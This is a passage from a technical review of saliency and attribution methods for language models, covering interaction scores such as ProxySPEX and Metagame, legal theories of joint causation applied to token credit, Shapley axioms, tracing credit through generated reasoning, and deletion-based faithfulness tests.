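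ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs on film reviews and image captions. Computing time fell less, by a factor of about 3 on film reviews and 5 on captions. On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a linear surrogate, and the gap grew with more masks because LASSO stopped improving. The tests used film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 parts. For a 400-word review, the number of masks ranged from about 6,900 to 27,700, so even ProxySPEX can take thousands of runs to explain one output.

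The fitted surrogate can also help find necessary sets. Butler and colleagues use an integer program to find the r parts whose joint removal should change the output most, without running the model again. If a prompt states a fact twice, the program can select both copies because the surrogate includes their interaction, whereas LASSO only gives each copy a separate weight. In the removal tests, removing the parts chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by LASSO.

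*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) improves the later step in which ProxySPEX converts Fourier coefficients into interaction indices such as those of the previous section. ProxySPEX discards its small coefficients before the conversion, which makes the indices less accurate. Keeping more coefficients reduces the error but makes the conversion much slower. The newer method, ProxySHAP, skips the Fourier coefficients and extracts the indices directly from its proxy model. It was consistently accurate across datasets and numbers of runs. Only KernelSHAP-IQ outperformed it, and that required a large number of runs.

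Some tasks may not need interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for maths problems, treating heads, not words, as the parts. A first-order method that searched all 1,024 heads using 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched only 96 heads using 500. ProxySPEX might have done better with more evaluations, since Butler and colleagues gave it ten times as many in similar experiments. Still, the result suggests that a first-order method can find a few important parts with fewer evaluations.

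### Metagame: pair scores from any saliency method

SPEX and ProxySPEX use only the model's outputs. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) instead starts from an existing saliency method and measures how the presence of one token changes another token's score.

Let score_i(S) be the score that the method gives token i when the prompt keeps only the tokens in S. Token i's own effect is its score when everything else is masked. The influence of token j on token i is the average of

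score_i(S with i and j) − score_i(S with i)

over sets S of the other tokens, with Shapley weights. A token's own effect and the influences of all the other tokens add up to its original score, so the method divides the score into parts without changing it.

For the idealised pairs, the results for one token are:

| Pair | Own effect | Other token's influence, leave-one-out | Leave-one-out score | Other token's influence, Shapley | Shapley value |
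|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Complementary | 0 | +1 | 1 | +½ | ½ |
| Redundant | 1 | −1 | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| Reversing | −1 | +3 | 2 | +3/2 | ½ |

The two parts of the Shapley value distinguish all four patterns. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for Shapley values, each influence is half the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. They also avoid the problem of Integrated Hessians counting some of the joint effect as separate effects.

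Other saliency methods can give two tokens different influences on each other. For example, if f = x₁ + x₁x₂² and both inputs equal 1, gradient times input gives each input a score of 2. Half of x₁'s score is its own effect and half is the influence of x₂, whereas all of x₂'s score comes from the influence of x₁. Baniecki and colleagues treat this asymmetry as information about the direction of the interaction, but here it results from how gradients handle the square. With masks, x₁x₂² is a joint effect of the two inputs, and their influences on each other are equal.

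As a test case, Baniecki and colleagues trained a transformer with only 760 parameters to add and subtract integers. When it subtracted −5, that number had little effect on its own, and most of its Shapley value came from its interaction with the minus operator. This makes sense because masking the operator removes the information about whether to add or subtract the number.

Metagame was then applied to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using AttnLRP as the underlying saliency method. AttnLRP traces an output back through the layers of a transformer. One prompt asks whether a recipe with honey butter is suitable for a vegan guest. AttnLRP scored "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, while Metagame highlighted the pairs ("is", "vegan") and ("honey", "butter"). The second pair is useful because honey butter is a single ingredient. In a radiology prompt, "pulmonary" scored higher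 when "embolism" was present. Another strong pair in that prompt was "class" and "ify", the two fragments of "classify", so some of the strongest interactions may reflect only how the tokenizer splits words.

On 21 prompts, Metagame ranked token pairs that people had marked as related higher than a baseline did. The baseline scored each pair by adding the two tokens' AttnLRP scores, which is a weak method when the scores have opposite signs and cancel. Baniecki and colleagues chose it to show what single-token scores miss, and they describe the language-model results as a qualitative showcase. Metagame can produce plausible pairs, but no test has yet shown that they predict the effect of edits as well as SPEX's interactions do.

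### Applying Metagame to attention bias optimisation

Metagame works with any saliency method that can score a masked prompt, so it could be used with ABO. The repair suggested earlier suppresses one token and learns the biases again. Combining ABO with Metagame would repeat this for many masks and average the results. A negative influence between two tokens would suggest that they are redundant causes, and a positive influence that they are complementary.

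Nobody seems to have tried this, and the amount of computation would be a serious obstacle. For Gemma, Baniecki and colleagues used 32(d − 1) masks for a prompt of d tokens. With 1,000 tokens and 50 to 200 optimisation steps per mask, ABO would need between 1.6 and 6.4 million steps. A shortlist of ten tokens would reduce this to between 14,400 and 57,600 steps, but it would ignore interactions with the rest of the prompt.

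ABO's scores would also need a different scale. They sum to one, so masking a token raises the others on average even if no tokens interact. If the masked token had 20% of the total, the remaining scores would rise by a quarter, and many unrelated pairs would look redundant. Using the biases before normalisation avoids this, but their overall level is arbitrary. The random starting values also add noise to each comparison, though using the same values for every mask could reduce it.

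### Small models and half-empty prompts

Most of the evidence on interactions in long prompts comes from DistilBERT and small Llama models. Butler and colleagues list Llama models with 8 billion parameters in their main text but one with 3 billion in their appendix. The trolley problem example uses a more capable model, but only on one short prompt. ProxySPEX has also handled 50,000 parts, but these were training images for an image classifier, and the analysis reused 300,000 retrained models from earlier work. None of these studies tests a large generative model on a prompt of many thousands of tokens.

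The parts are also usually larger than tokens. HotpotQA's 64 to 127 parts are sentences, so an interaction between two words in the same sentence counts as an effect of that sentence alone. Dividing the prompt into words would produce many more parts and could change how much of the variance comes from interactions.

Another limitation is that random masks remove much of the prompt at once. With 100 sentences, a uniform mask almost always removes between 35 and 65, and only one mask in eight keeps all three sentences of a particular chain of evidence. The large share of variance due to interactions on HotpotQA therefore mainly describes how the model behaves when much of the evidence is missing. Interactions could matter less when someone deletes only one or two sentences.

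Kang and colleagues replaced every masked word or sentence with a marker for unknown words, so some of the interactions they found could come from the models' reactions to these markers. Baniecki and colleagues tried different ways of masking with CLIP and got similar results, but Kang and colleagues tested only one kind of marker on text.

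## How credit should be divided among joint causes

The methods described so far score joint causes differently partly because they are based on different ideas of what a score should mean. Suppose a document states a password twice and a model repeats it. One person says that each copy deserves half the credit, and another says that neither copy mattered because the model could have repeated the password without it. Running the model on more masked prompts wouldn't settle the argument, because the two people may already agree on the result of every mask. Lawyers and philosophers have long had the same argument about the causes of fires and the outcomes of votes.

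### The but-for test and the two fires

Courts usually ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, criticise this test with the example of two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either fire alone would have been enough. The test counts neither fire as a cause, because the other would still have destroyed the house, but almost everyone regards both as causes.

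Leave-one-out is the but-for test with a number attached, which is why it gives redundant tokens a score of zero.

Some lawyers defend the but-for test by describing the injury in more detail. If the injury is destruction "by two fires", both fires become necessary. Wright and Puppe reply that this trick can make anything a cause if the description mentions it, even the hat an injured person was wearing. For a language model, the same trick would be to explain the exact probability of the answer. Masking one copy of the password might lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.98, so that copy would be a but-for cause of the 0.99. But masking an irrelevant sentence would probably change the probability slightly too, so that sentence would also count as a cause.

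Others apply the test to both fires together, since the house would have survived if neither fire had occurred. But the two fires plus an irrelevant condition would also pass the test. Similarly, a necessary set of tokens can contain an irrelevant word unless the search checks that the set is minimal.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Wright's test, which he named NESS in 1985, counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The first fire, the house, oxygen and dry fuel form a set that is sufficient to destroy the house without the second fire. The set is no longer sufficient if the first fire is removed, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, judged Wright's analysis the most influential of its time, particularly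 for the law of civil wrongs.

In the password prompt, the question and the first copy together are enough to produce the answer, but the question alone isn't, so the first copy is a cause. The second copy is a cause for the same reason. The tokens in complementary and reversing pairs are causes too. On masked prompts, the NESS causes are the tokens that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set.

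But Wright and Puppe require more than this. Suppose the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. The second would have been enough to destroy it, but only the first was a cause. Wright and Puppe call this preemption. Something similar could happen in a model that reads the password from the first copy and uses the second only if the first is missing. Masking the copies would give the same results as masking the redundant pair, even though only the first copy supplied the answer in the original run. Telling the two cases apart requires looking inside the model, for example at what the attention heads carried from each copy.

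Wright and Puppe disagree about one kind of surplus cause. Suppose a motion needs two votes, and one person casts two while another casts one. Wright counts the single vote as a cause, because it could complete a sufficient set together with "at least one" of the other person's votes. Puppe doesn't, because the other person's two votes were enough alone and the single vote never could be. Similarly, a prompt might contain a clear statement of a fact and a hint that is too weak to produce the answer alone. Masking the hint would never change the answer, so the Shapley value and every other method based only on masks would give the hint no credit, consistent with Puppe's view.

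The NESS test lists causes without assigning them shares. Wright and Puppe consider this a strength, because whether something was a cause is a question of fact, while its degree of responsibility depends on norms. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, also treats the division of liability as a separate issue. On this view, giving each copy of the password a score of ½ in a saliency map adds a judgment about fairness to the facts about the model.

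### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define causes within a model made of variables and equations. In one of their examples, a forest fire starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist lights a match. When both happen, the fire doesn't depend on the match, but Halpern and Pearl still count the match as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if there had been no lightning.

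Their definition has three conditions:

- The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- Under some contingency, meaning some setting of other variables, the outcome disappears when the cause changes. With the cause in place, the outcome must still occur under this contingency, even if parts of the process leading from cause to outcome return to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

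Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no definition into a number:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility can be defined as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1.

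When the causes are tokens, the outcome has to be an event that either occurs or doesn't, so in the table below the output counts as present when the target is at least ½.

| Pair | But-for cause | NESS cause | Responsibility of each token | Shapley value of each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Yes | Yes | 1 | ½ |
| Redundant | No | Yes | ½ | ½ |
| Reversing | Yes | Yes | 1 | ½ |

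Responsibility distinguishes complementary from redundant causes without giving redundant tokens a score of zero. If a prompt contains ten copies of a password and the model needs only one, each copy has a responsibility of 1/10, while ten tokens that are all needed have a responsibility of 1 each. But a score of ½ doesn't show which other token is the substitute, and in a review that says "never fails", a score of 1 doesn't show that "never" would make the review negative without "fails". Computing the scores can also be slow, because it may require a search through many sets of tokens.

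In cases of preemption, the division of responsibility again depends on which variables the model includes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the only variables are the two throws and the broken bottle, each throw has a responsibility of ½. Adding variables that record which rock hit the bottle raises Suzy's responsibility to 1 and lowers Billy's to 0, although Suzy's stays at ½ if the definition excludes the unrealistic contingency in which Billy throws accurately but misses. Halpern and Pearl welcome this dependence because it focuses debate on whether the chosen variables represent the situation well.

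An experimenter who has only masked outputs knows which tokens were in the input but not which ones the model used. One way to handle this uncertainty is Chockler and Halpern's notion of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations that someone considers possible. Suppose the model is equally likely to have used both copies of the password or only the first. The first copy's expected responsibility is then ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, and the second copy's is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼.

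### What the Shapley axioms assume

The Shapley value follows from the four axioms in the section on interaction scores: efficiency, symmetry, linearity (or additivity) and the null-player (or dummy) axiom. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom are enough to give each token a share of 1/k when the output needs k tokens together. The same three axioms also give each of k redundant tokens a share of 1/k.

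Linearity matters when the causes are not all interchangeable. If a prompt contains a question and two copies of the answer, its value function is the joint effect of the question and the first copy, plus the joint effect of the question and the second, minus the joint effect of all three. The question's Shapley value is ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔, and each copy's is ½ − ⅓ = ⅙. With n copies, the question's value is n/(n + 1), so ten copies would raise it to 10/11 and lower each copy's value to 1/110. The question's role is the same however many copies there are, and its responsibility is 1 in every case.

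Whether these results are reasonable depends on whether the axioms suit the purpose. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) notes that variants of the axioms appeared earlier in work on sharing costs, where efficiency is an obvious requirement because the payments must add up to the bill. Efficiency would be just as natural if a company split a fixed fee per answer among the publishers of the passages the model used. Two publishers should then get half each, whether the model needed both passages or could have used either one alone.

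*Feature Importance* (2023) finds no clear reason why the importance of features should add up to a fixed total. When two tokens are each completely necessary for an output, giving each a responsibility of 1 expresses this better than giving each ½, even though the responsibilities then add up to 2.

Without the efficiency axiom, many other scores become possible. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that any weighted average of a token's marginal contributions satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom. It also satisfies symmetry if the weights depend only on how many other tokens are present. Leave-one-out scores and the coefficients of a linear surrogate fitted to uniform masks are both such averages, so only efficiency, of the four axioms, rules them out.

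Adopting responsibility also means giving up linearity, another of Shapley's axioms. If an average gives a weight of a to a token's contribution without its partner and 1 − a to its contribution with it, a complementary token scores 1 − a and a redundant token scores a. These scores always add up to 1, while the corresponding responsibilities, 1 and ½, add up to 1½, so no value of a produces both.

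Responsibility is harder to apply to long answers than a linear method is. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a linear method's scores for the whole answer are the sums of its scores for each answer token. Responsibility scores can't be summed this way, and they require a separate decision about when the whole answer counts as present.

Linearity is also hard to justify when causes interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the Shapley value is unique only because it must satisfy all the axioms at once, and that it matches intuitions about importance mainly in additive models. In one non-additive example, each of d features gets 1/d of the output, whatever its value.

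Symmetry can credit a sentence that played no part in producing the answer, even though it seems the easiest axiom to accept. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) interprets it as anonymity, meaning that players with the same marginal contributions are treated identically. If a prompt gives a password in two sentences, the model may use one copy but be able to fall back on the other when the first is masked. Both copies then have the same marginal contributions on masked prompts, so symmetry gives the unused copy half the credit.

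### Stating the question before computing a score

These disagreements would matter less if people stated what their saliency scores were for. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a saliency score for generated text has no fixed meaning without such a statement. The proposed "contract" specifies the output, the process that generated it, the numerical score to explain, what to hold fixed, and which parts of the text can receive credit.

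Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Someone asking what helped the model predict "noir" as the next token can give much of the credit to the words already generated, "Le chien est", which are legitimate causes. To find which word of the prompt accounts for "noir", one can instead hold the French words fixed and divide the credit among the prompt tokens, in which case "black" receives the most. One can also explain the whole French sentence from the prompt.

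Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for computing scores for the next token and reading them as an explanation of how the prompt led to the output. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and most of the credit goes to the words of the summary just before the invented fact. A reader can't conclude from these scores that the document had nothing to do with the error, because a sentence in the document may have led the model to write those words.

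To measure how much the choice matters, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to short answers from OLMoE-1B-7B for 120 questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's generated words received 29% of the total, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, mainly the one that marks the beginning of the text. Holding the generated words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and only about half of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same.

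Changing the scale had a similar effect. Scores for the logit, the probability and the log-probability of the same token had rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

Some of these differences may come from numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The selection of sub-networks can change abruptly as integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the prompt. In a test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores differed from its expected total by a median of 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps. Holding the selection of sub-networks fixed reduced the error to 17% at 200 steps. Nguyen also used only one attribution method, and the answers had at most 16 tokens.

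The scores therefore violated efficiency badly on this model, but their rankings were still useful. Removing tokens in order of their scores worked better than removing them in random order for 91% of the targets, and adding them in order of their scores worked better than adding them in random order for 78%. Whether the scores add up correctly seems to have little to do with whether they identify influential tokens.

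Nguyen's contract determines which value function to use, but not how to divide an interaction. Two people can agree on all five elements of the contract, and one can still score a complementary pair 1 and 1 while the other scores it ½ and ½. Nguyen also says the appropriate contract depends on the application. However, the choice of what to hold fixed can remove an interaction, as when ContextCite never masks the question.

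### When one cause produces another

The problem of generated text becomes more serious when a model reasons at length before it answers. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 8B questions that required finding several facts in a long text, then used AttnLRP to attribute each final answer to all the text before it. The reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning got longer.

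When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant prompt tokens were among the top 10% of prompt tokens by score, compared with less than 10% when it reasoned first. The ranking left out the reasoning tokens, so the drop means that the prompt tokens themselves were ranked less accurately. Rescaling the prompt's scores to make up for the credit lost to the reasoning wouldn't correct the ranking.

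Suppose a prompt includes a document that contains a password, and the model writes "The document gives the password as Yin" before answering "Yin". If an experimenter keeps this reasoning and masks the password sentence in the document, the model can still copy the password from its reasoning. If the experimenter masks the reasoning instead, the model can copy the password from the document. The two look like redundant causes, with a Shapley value of ½ each. But the reasoning contains the password only because the document did, so masking the document's sentence before the model starts reasoning removes both copies.

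Halpern and Pearl's approach can represent this with an equation that makes the reasoning depend on the document. The document's sentence then has a responsibility of 1, because removing it also removes the password from the reasoning. The reasoning has a responsibility of ½, because the answer depends on it only if that sentence is missing.

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, follows the chain backwards. It first attributes the answer to all the earlier text. The scores of the reasoning tokens then become weights for a second pass, which attributes those tokens to the text before them, and the method can repeat this step. To save time, each pass treats a whole span of tokens as one target by adding up their vectors. A source with contribution z to a target vector y gets the score

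max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. The score measures how much the target vector would shrink without the contribution. Pan and colleagues say that it describes how much information moves from the source to the target, not a direct causal effect. It also can't be negative, so it can't show that a token opposed the answer.

Newer methods handle the chain differently. VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, adds up the contributions along all direct and indirect paths instead of stopping after a few steps. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the response fixed and estimates how masking parts of the context would change the response's log-probability. If the response includes the reasoning, the prompt gets credit for the reasoning as well as the final answer. DeltaTrace's scores can be negative. In needle-in-a-haystack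 tests on one model, it recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace did.

Long conversations between a model, its user and its tools have the same problem. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each intermediate turn back through its own context. On the TauBench dataset, this found 87% of the original sources on average, compared with 18% when the same scores were applied only once. Tracing also helped when the scores came from a text-similarity search that used nothing from inside the model. The improvement therefore seems to come more from tracing each link of the chain separately than from better scoring.

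Tracing everything back to the prompt isn't always right either. If a model reads two prices correctly but adds them wrongly, the mistake arises in the reasoning. Someone fixing the mistake should look at the addition, but following the chain back to the document is still the right way to check where the prices came from.

### Selecting, supplying and formatting

Tokens can also contribute to an answer in ways that differ in kind. Suppose that a document gives the passwords of two zones, "Yin" for Hagazin and "Vin" for another zone. An instruction asks for capital letters, and a question asks for the password of Hagazin. A model that follows the prompt perfectly would respond to small edits like this:

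| Edit | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | YIN |
| The document gives Hagazin's password as "Kin" | KIN |
| The question asks about the other zone | VIN |
| The instruction asks for lower case | yin |

The question determines which sentence is relevant, that sentence contains the answer, and the instruction sets the format. If the target is the exact text "YIN", the model no longer produces it when any one of the three is masked. Each is therefore a but-for cause and a NESS cause, with a responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of ⅓, so none of these rules distinguishes their roles.

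*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes a similar distinction in human explanation, between flipping a light switch, which causes the light to turn on, and installing the switch, which enables someone to flip it. Both are necessary for the light, but people would cite them in answer to different questions about it. In the password prompt, the stored sentence is closer to installing the switch, and the question is closer to flipping it.

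A more specific target can reveal some of the roles. If any capitalisation of "Yin" counts, the instruction becomes a null player, and the question and the sentence share the credit. If the target is the log-odds of "YIN" compared with "yin", nearly all the credit should go to the instruction. Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig (2022), who found that explaining why a model chose one token over a particular alternative gave more interpretable scores than explaining the token alone. But each comparison needs its own set of scores, so the roles still can't be measured on one scale.

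### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is still useful when someone has to choose. Someone cutting a prompt to half its length, for example, has to compare the question, the stored sentence and the instruction, even though their roles differ. The comparison is also meaningful if the target and the masking method are fixed, because the effect of masking each part is then a change in the same log-odds, measured in the same unit.

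However, the right ranking depends on what the person plans to do. Suppose the question always stays in the prompt, having at least one of two copies of a password adds 0.8 to the target, and an instruction adds another 0.2. Leave-one-out gives each copy 0 and the instruction 0.2. The Shapley value gives each copy 0.4 and the instruction 0.2, which reverses the order. The leave-one-out ranking is right for someone who plans to delete one item, but not for someone who plans to delete several.

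The size of the scores is harder to defend than their order. *Feature Importance* questions whether a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. In the earlier example with ten copies of a password, the question's Shapley value is 100 times that of each copy, mostly because of how often the document repeats the password.

Courts have had a similar difficulty with phrases such as "substantial factor", which require a cause to be significant as well as real. Wright and Puppe object that this mixes what happened with who should be responsible. A saliency score can mix these questions in the same way, since a low score may mean that the model hardly used a token or that the token shared its credit with many copies. Someone who wants to stop the model from revealing a password needs to know which is true.

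## Testing attribution when several tokens are causes

Most tests of saliency methods check either that the scores fall on relevant text or that removing the highest-scoring text changes the output. A method can pass both checks without showing that two tokens work together, and sometimes even when it finds only one of them.

### What the Hit Ratio adds up

The Hit Ratio adds up the saliency on the system prompt, the secret message and the question, so how a method divides saliency among them doesn't affect the result. A map gets 100% whether all its saliency is on the token "Yin" or spread evenly over the message and the question. A map with all its saliency on the system prompt also gets 100%, although the model could probably find the password without that prompt's instruction to keep its answer short. Zhang and colleagues don't describe masking each part to see what it contributes.

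In the earlier prompt with a question and two copies of the password, leave-one-out gives the question a score of 1 and each copy 0, while the Shapley value gives the question ⅔ and each copy ⅙. Both methods have a Hit Ratio of 100%, even though leave-one-out gives the password no credit. Reporting the share for each part separately would reveal this, but it wouldn't show whether the copies are substitutes.

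The test with longer passwords changes the number of output tokens but not how the input tokens interact, so it doesn't show how the methods handle interacting input tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't state how long the passwords are, and the row for equal scores is the same as in the single-token test. On LLaMA2-7B at 1,000 tokens, for example, the value is 7.50% in both tests, or 75 relevant tokens. One more token in the message would have raised it to about 7.6%, so either the messages kept their length or the row comes from the earlier test.

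The changes between the two tests are also hard to interpret. At 4,000 tokens on the same model, ABO drops from 18.83% to 14.49% and AT2 from 6.62% to 4.41%, so ABO loses more percentage points but a smaller share of its original result. AtMan's Hit Ratio on Mistral-7B at 10,000 tokens rises from 3.12% to 5.41%.

### Removing the highlighted text, or everything else

Deletion tests use the model's own behaviour instead of a list of relevant parts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, proposed two such measures. If R is the set of tokens that an explanation highlights, then

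comprehensiveness = v(all tokens) − v(all tokens except R)

sufficiency = v(all tokens) − v(R)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the output disappears without the highlighted text. It has low sufficiency in this notation, because the highlighted text alone preserves the output. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. JoPA's probability ratio is a form of comprehensiveness, and pruning a prompt to its top-scoring tokens tests sufficiency.

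For the idealised pairs, the two measures give these results:

| Pair | Comprehensiveness, one token highlighted | Comprehensiveness, both | Sufficiency, one token highlighted | Sufficiency, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Complementary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness can't detect a missing complementary token, since removing either one destroys the output. Sufficiency can't detect a missing copy, since one copy is enough to produce the output. For the reversing pair, comprehensiveness is higher for one word than for both, so the complete explanation scores worse than an incomplete one. Using both measures on the same set of tokens catches every incomplete explanation in the table. However, the complete pair has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 in all four rows, so even a perfect result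 doesn't show how the tokens interact.

A comprehensiveness of 0 is also ambiguous because it can occur either when no token matters much to the model or when an explanation highlights only one of several redundant tokens, although the model may depend heavily on the information they share. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained models on random sequences of punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. With BERT, plain gradients had a strong position bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, their top-scoring tokens were 0.44 away from an even spread over positions, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for five other methods. But both deletion measures were close to 0 for every method, because no token mattered much to the model.

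Deletion scores can also rise without any improvement in the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an algorithm that raised the comprehensiveness score of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65 on one dataset, while the F1 score of the model's predictions stayed at 58.2. The algorithm presumably recognises inputs with missing text and treats them differently, since the paper also reports the accuracy of a "case detector".

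### Correcting for the amount of text that remains

A method that highlighted the whole prompt would score perfectly on both deletion measures, so a fair comparison has to limit how much text each method may highlight. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a version of this problem in two existing metrics, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and Soft-NC removes it with that probability. Both then measure how much the next-token distribution changes.

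Methods with higher average scores therefore keep more text under Soft-NS and remove more under Soft-NC. On film reviews with a Llama model, the expected number of retained words was 80 for random scores and 18 for integrated gradients. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had a higher Soft-NS, at 0.138 with 62 retained words.

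Their correction raises every score s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(1/n) Σ s_i^α = π

All methods then keep the same expected share of the text, and the transformation preserves each method's ranking of the tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the measurement for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise each curve by the area under it. They call the corrected metrics π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

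With the correction, Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both of the main models, but no method dominated on π-Soft-NS. The averages of the eight non-random methods ranged from 0.459 to 0.505 on one model, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and from 0.419 to 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.365. The methods generally did better than random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods rank the top tokens badly.

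Joint causes could explain part of both results. Consider a prompt of two tokens with π = ½. One map gives them scores of 1 and 0, and another gives ½ and ½, so both maps keep one token on average. If the tokens are complementary, the first map never preserves the output, and the second preserves it a quarter of the time. If they are redundant, the first map always preserves the output, and the second preserves it three quarters of the time. The better distribution of scores therefore depends on the kind of cause, and there may be no clearly best method on sufficiency for a dataset that contains both kinds.

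Larger groups of complementary tokens would also make low values of π uninformative. If the output needs five tokens and each survives with probability 0.5, all five survive only 3% of the time, compared with 59% at a probability of 0.9. Huang and Chan didn't separate their examples by type of interaction, so this explanation is untested.

They also offer a version of the metrics that holds the model's attention fixed at its values on the original prompt. This version is useful for questions about what information the model moved. In the induction example, "Tamsin Orlov … Tamsin", it would probably underrate both occurrences of "Tamsin". Those tokens matter mainly because they direct attention to "Orlov".

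### Planting a joint cause

An experimenter can also train a model to depend on particular tokens and check whether a saliency method finds them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text classifiers with three kinds of planted shortcut:

- A single token determines the label.
- An indicator token determines the label only if a separate context token is also in the text.
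- Two tokens determine the label by their order, so that "#0 … #1" means one label and "#1 … #0" means the other.

The researchers inserted the tokens into copies of real examples, which made the training data 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some of the original examples without changing the label, so that a single token would not reliably predict the label. The trained models were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with the shortcut, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate.

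The table gives precision on IMDB film reviews. Precision is the share of the one or two highest-scoring tokens that were planted. The table lists configurations that found the single token almost every time. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
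| BERT | LIME, 3,000 masks | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 masks | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Every method does worse on pairs than on single tokens, so a test with one planted cause doesn't show that a method can find two. A precision near 0.5 often means that the method found one token and missed the other. On the toxicity dataset, gradient lengths for the LSTM had a precision of 0.56 on ordered pairs, and a reader would have had to go down the ranking to the 13th token on average to find both.

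The test does not fully confirm that the models needed both tokens. Every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete shortcut, so a model that read the indicator token and ignored the context token would also be 100% accurate. A precision of 0.5 would then be correct. This probably isn't what happened on the toxicity data, where integrated gradients reached a precision of 0.95 for the LSTM with the token-in-context shortcut, while gradient lengths reached only 0.54. Masking the context token and checking whether accuracy falls to 50% would show whether the models needed both tokens.

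A saliency map with perfect precision still doesn't show the rule that determines the label. The texts "#0 … #1" and "#1 … #0" can have opposite labels but the same two highlighted tokens, so the map doesn't show that order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that salience scores don't reveal interactions between features, and they suggest using the same protocol to test methods designed for interactions.

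None of the three shortcuts is redundant, but Kamp and colleagues built a dataset that comes close to redundancy. Each text has three sentences, and either all or none of them describe a causal relation, so a model can classify the text from any one sentence. Each group of three sentences appears in all six orders, so a method without position bias should place its top-scoring token in each sentence position equally often. With BERT, the top-scoring tokens fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. With ModernBERT, a newer model, the bias on causal texts ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a variant of SHAP.

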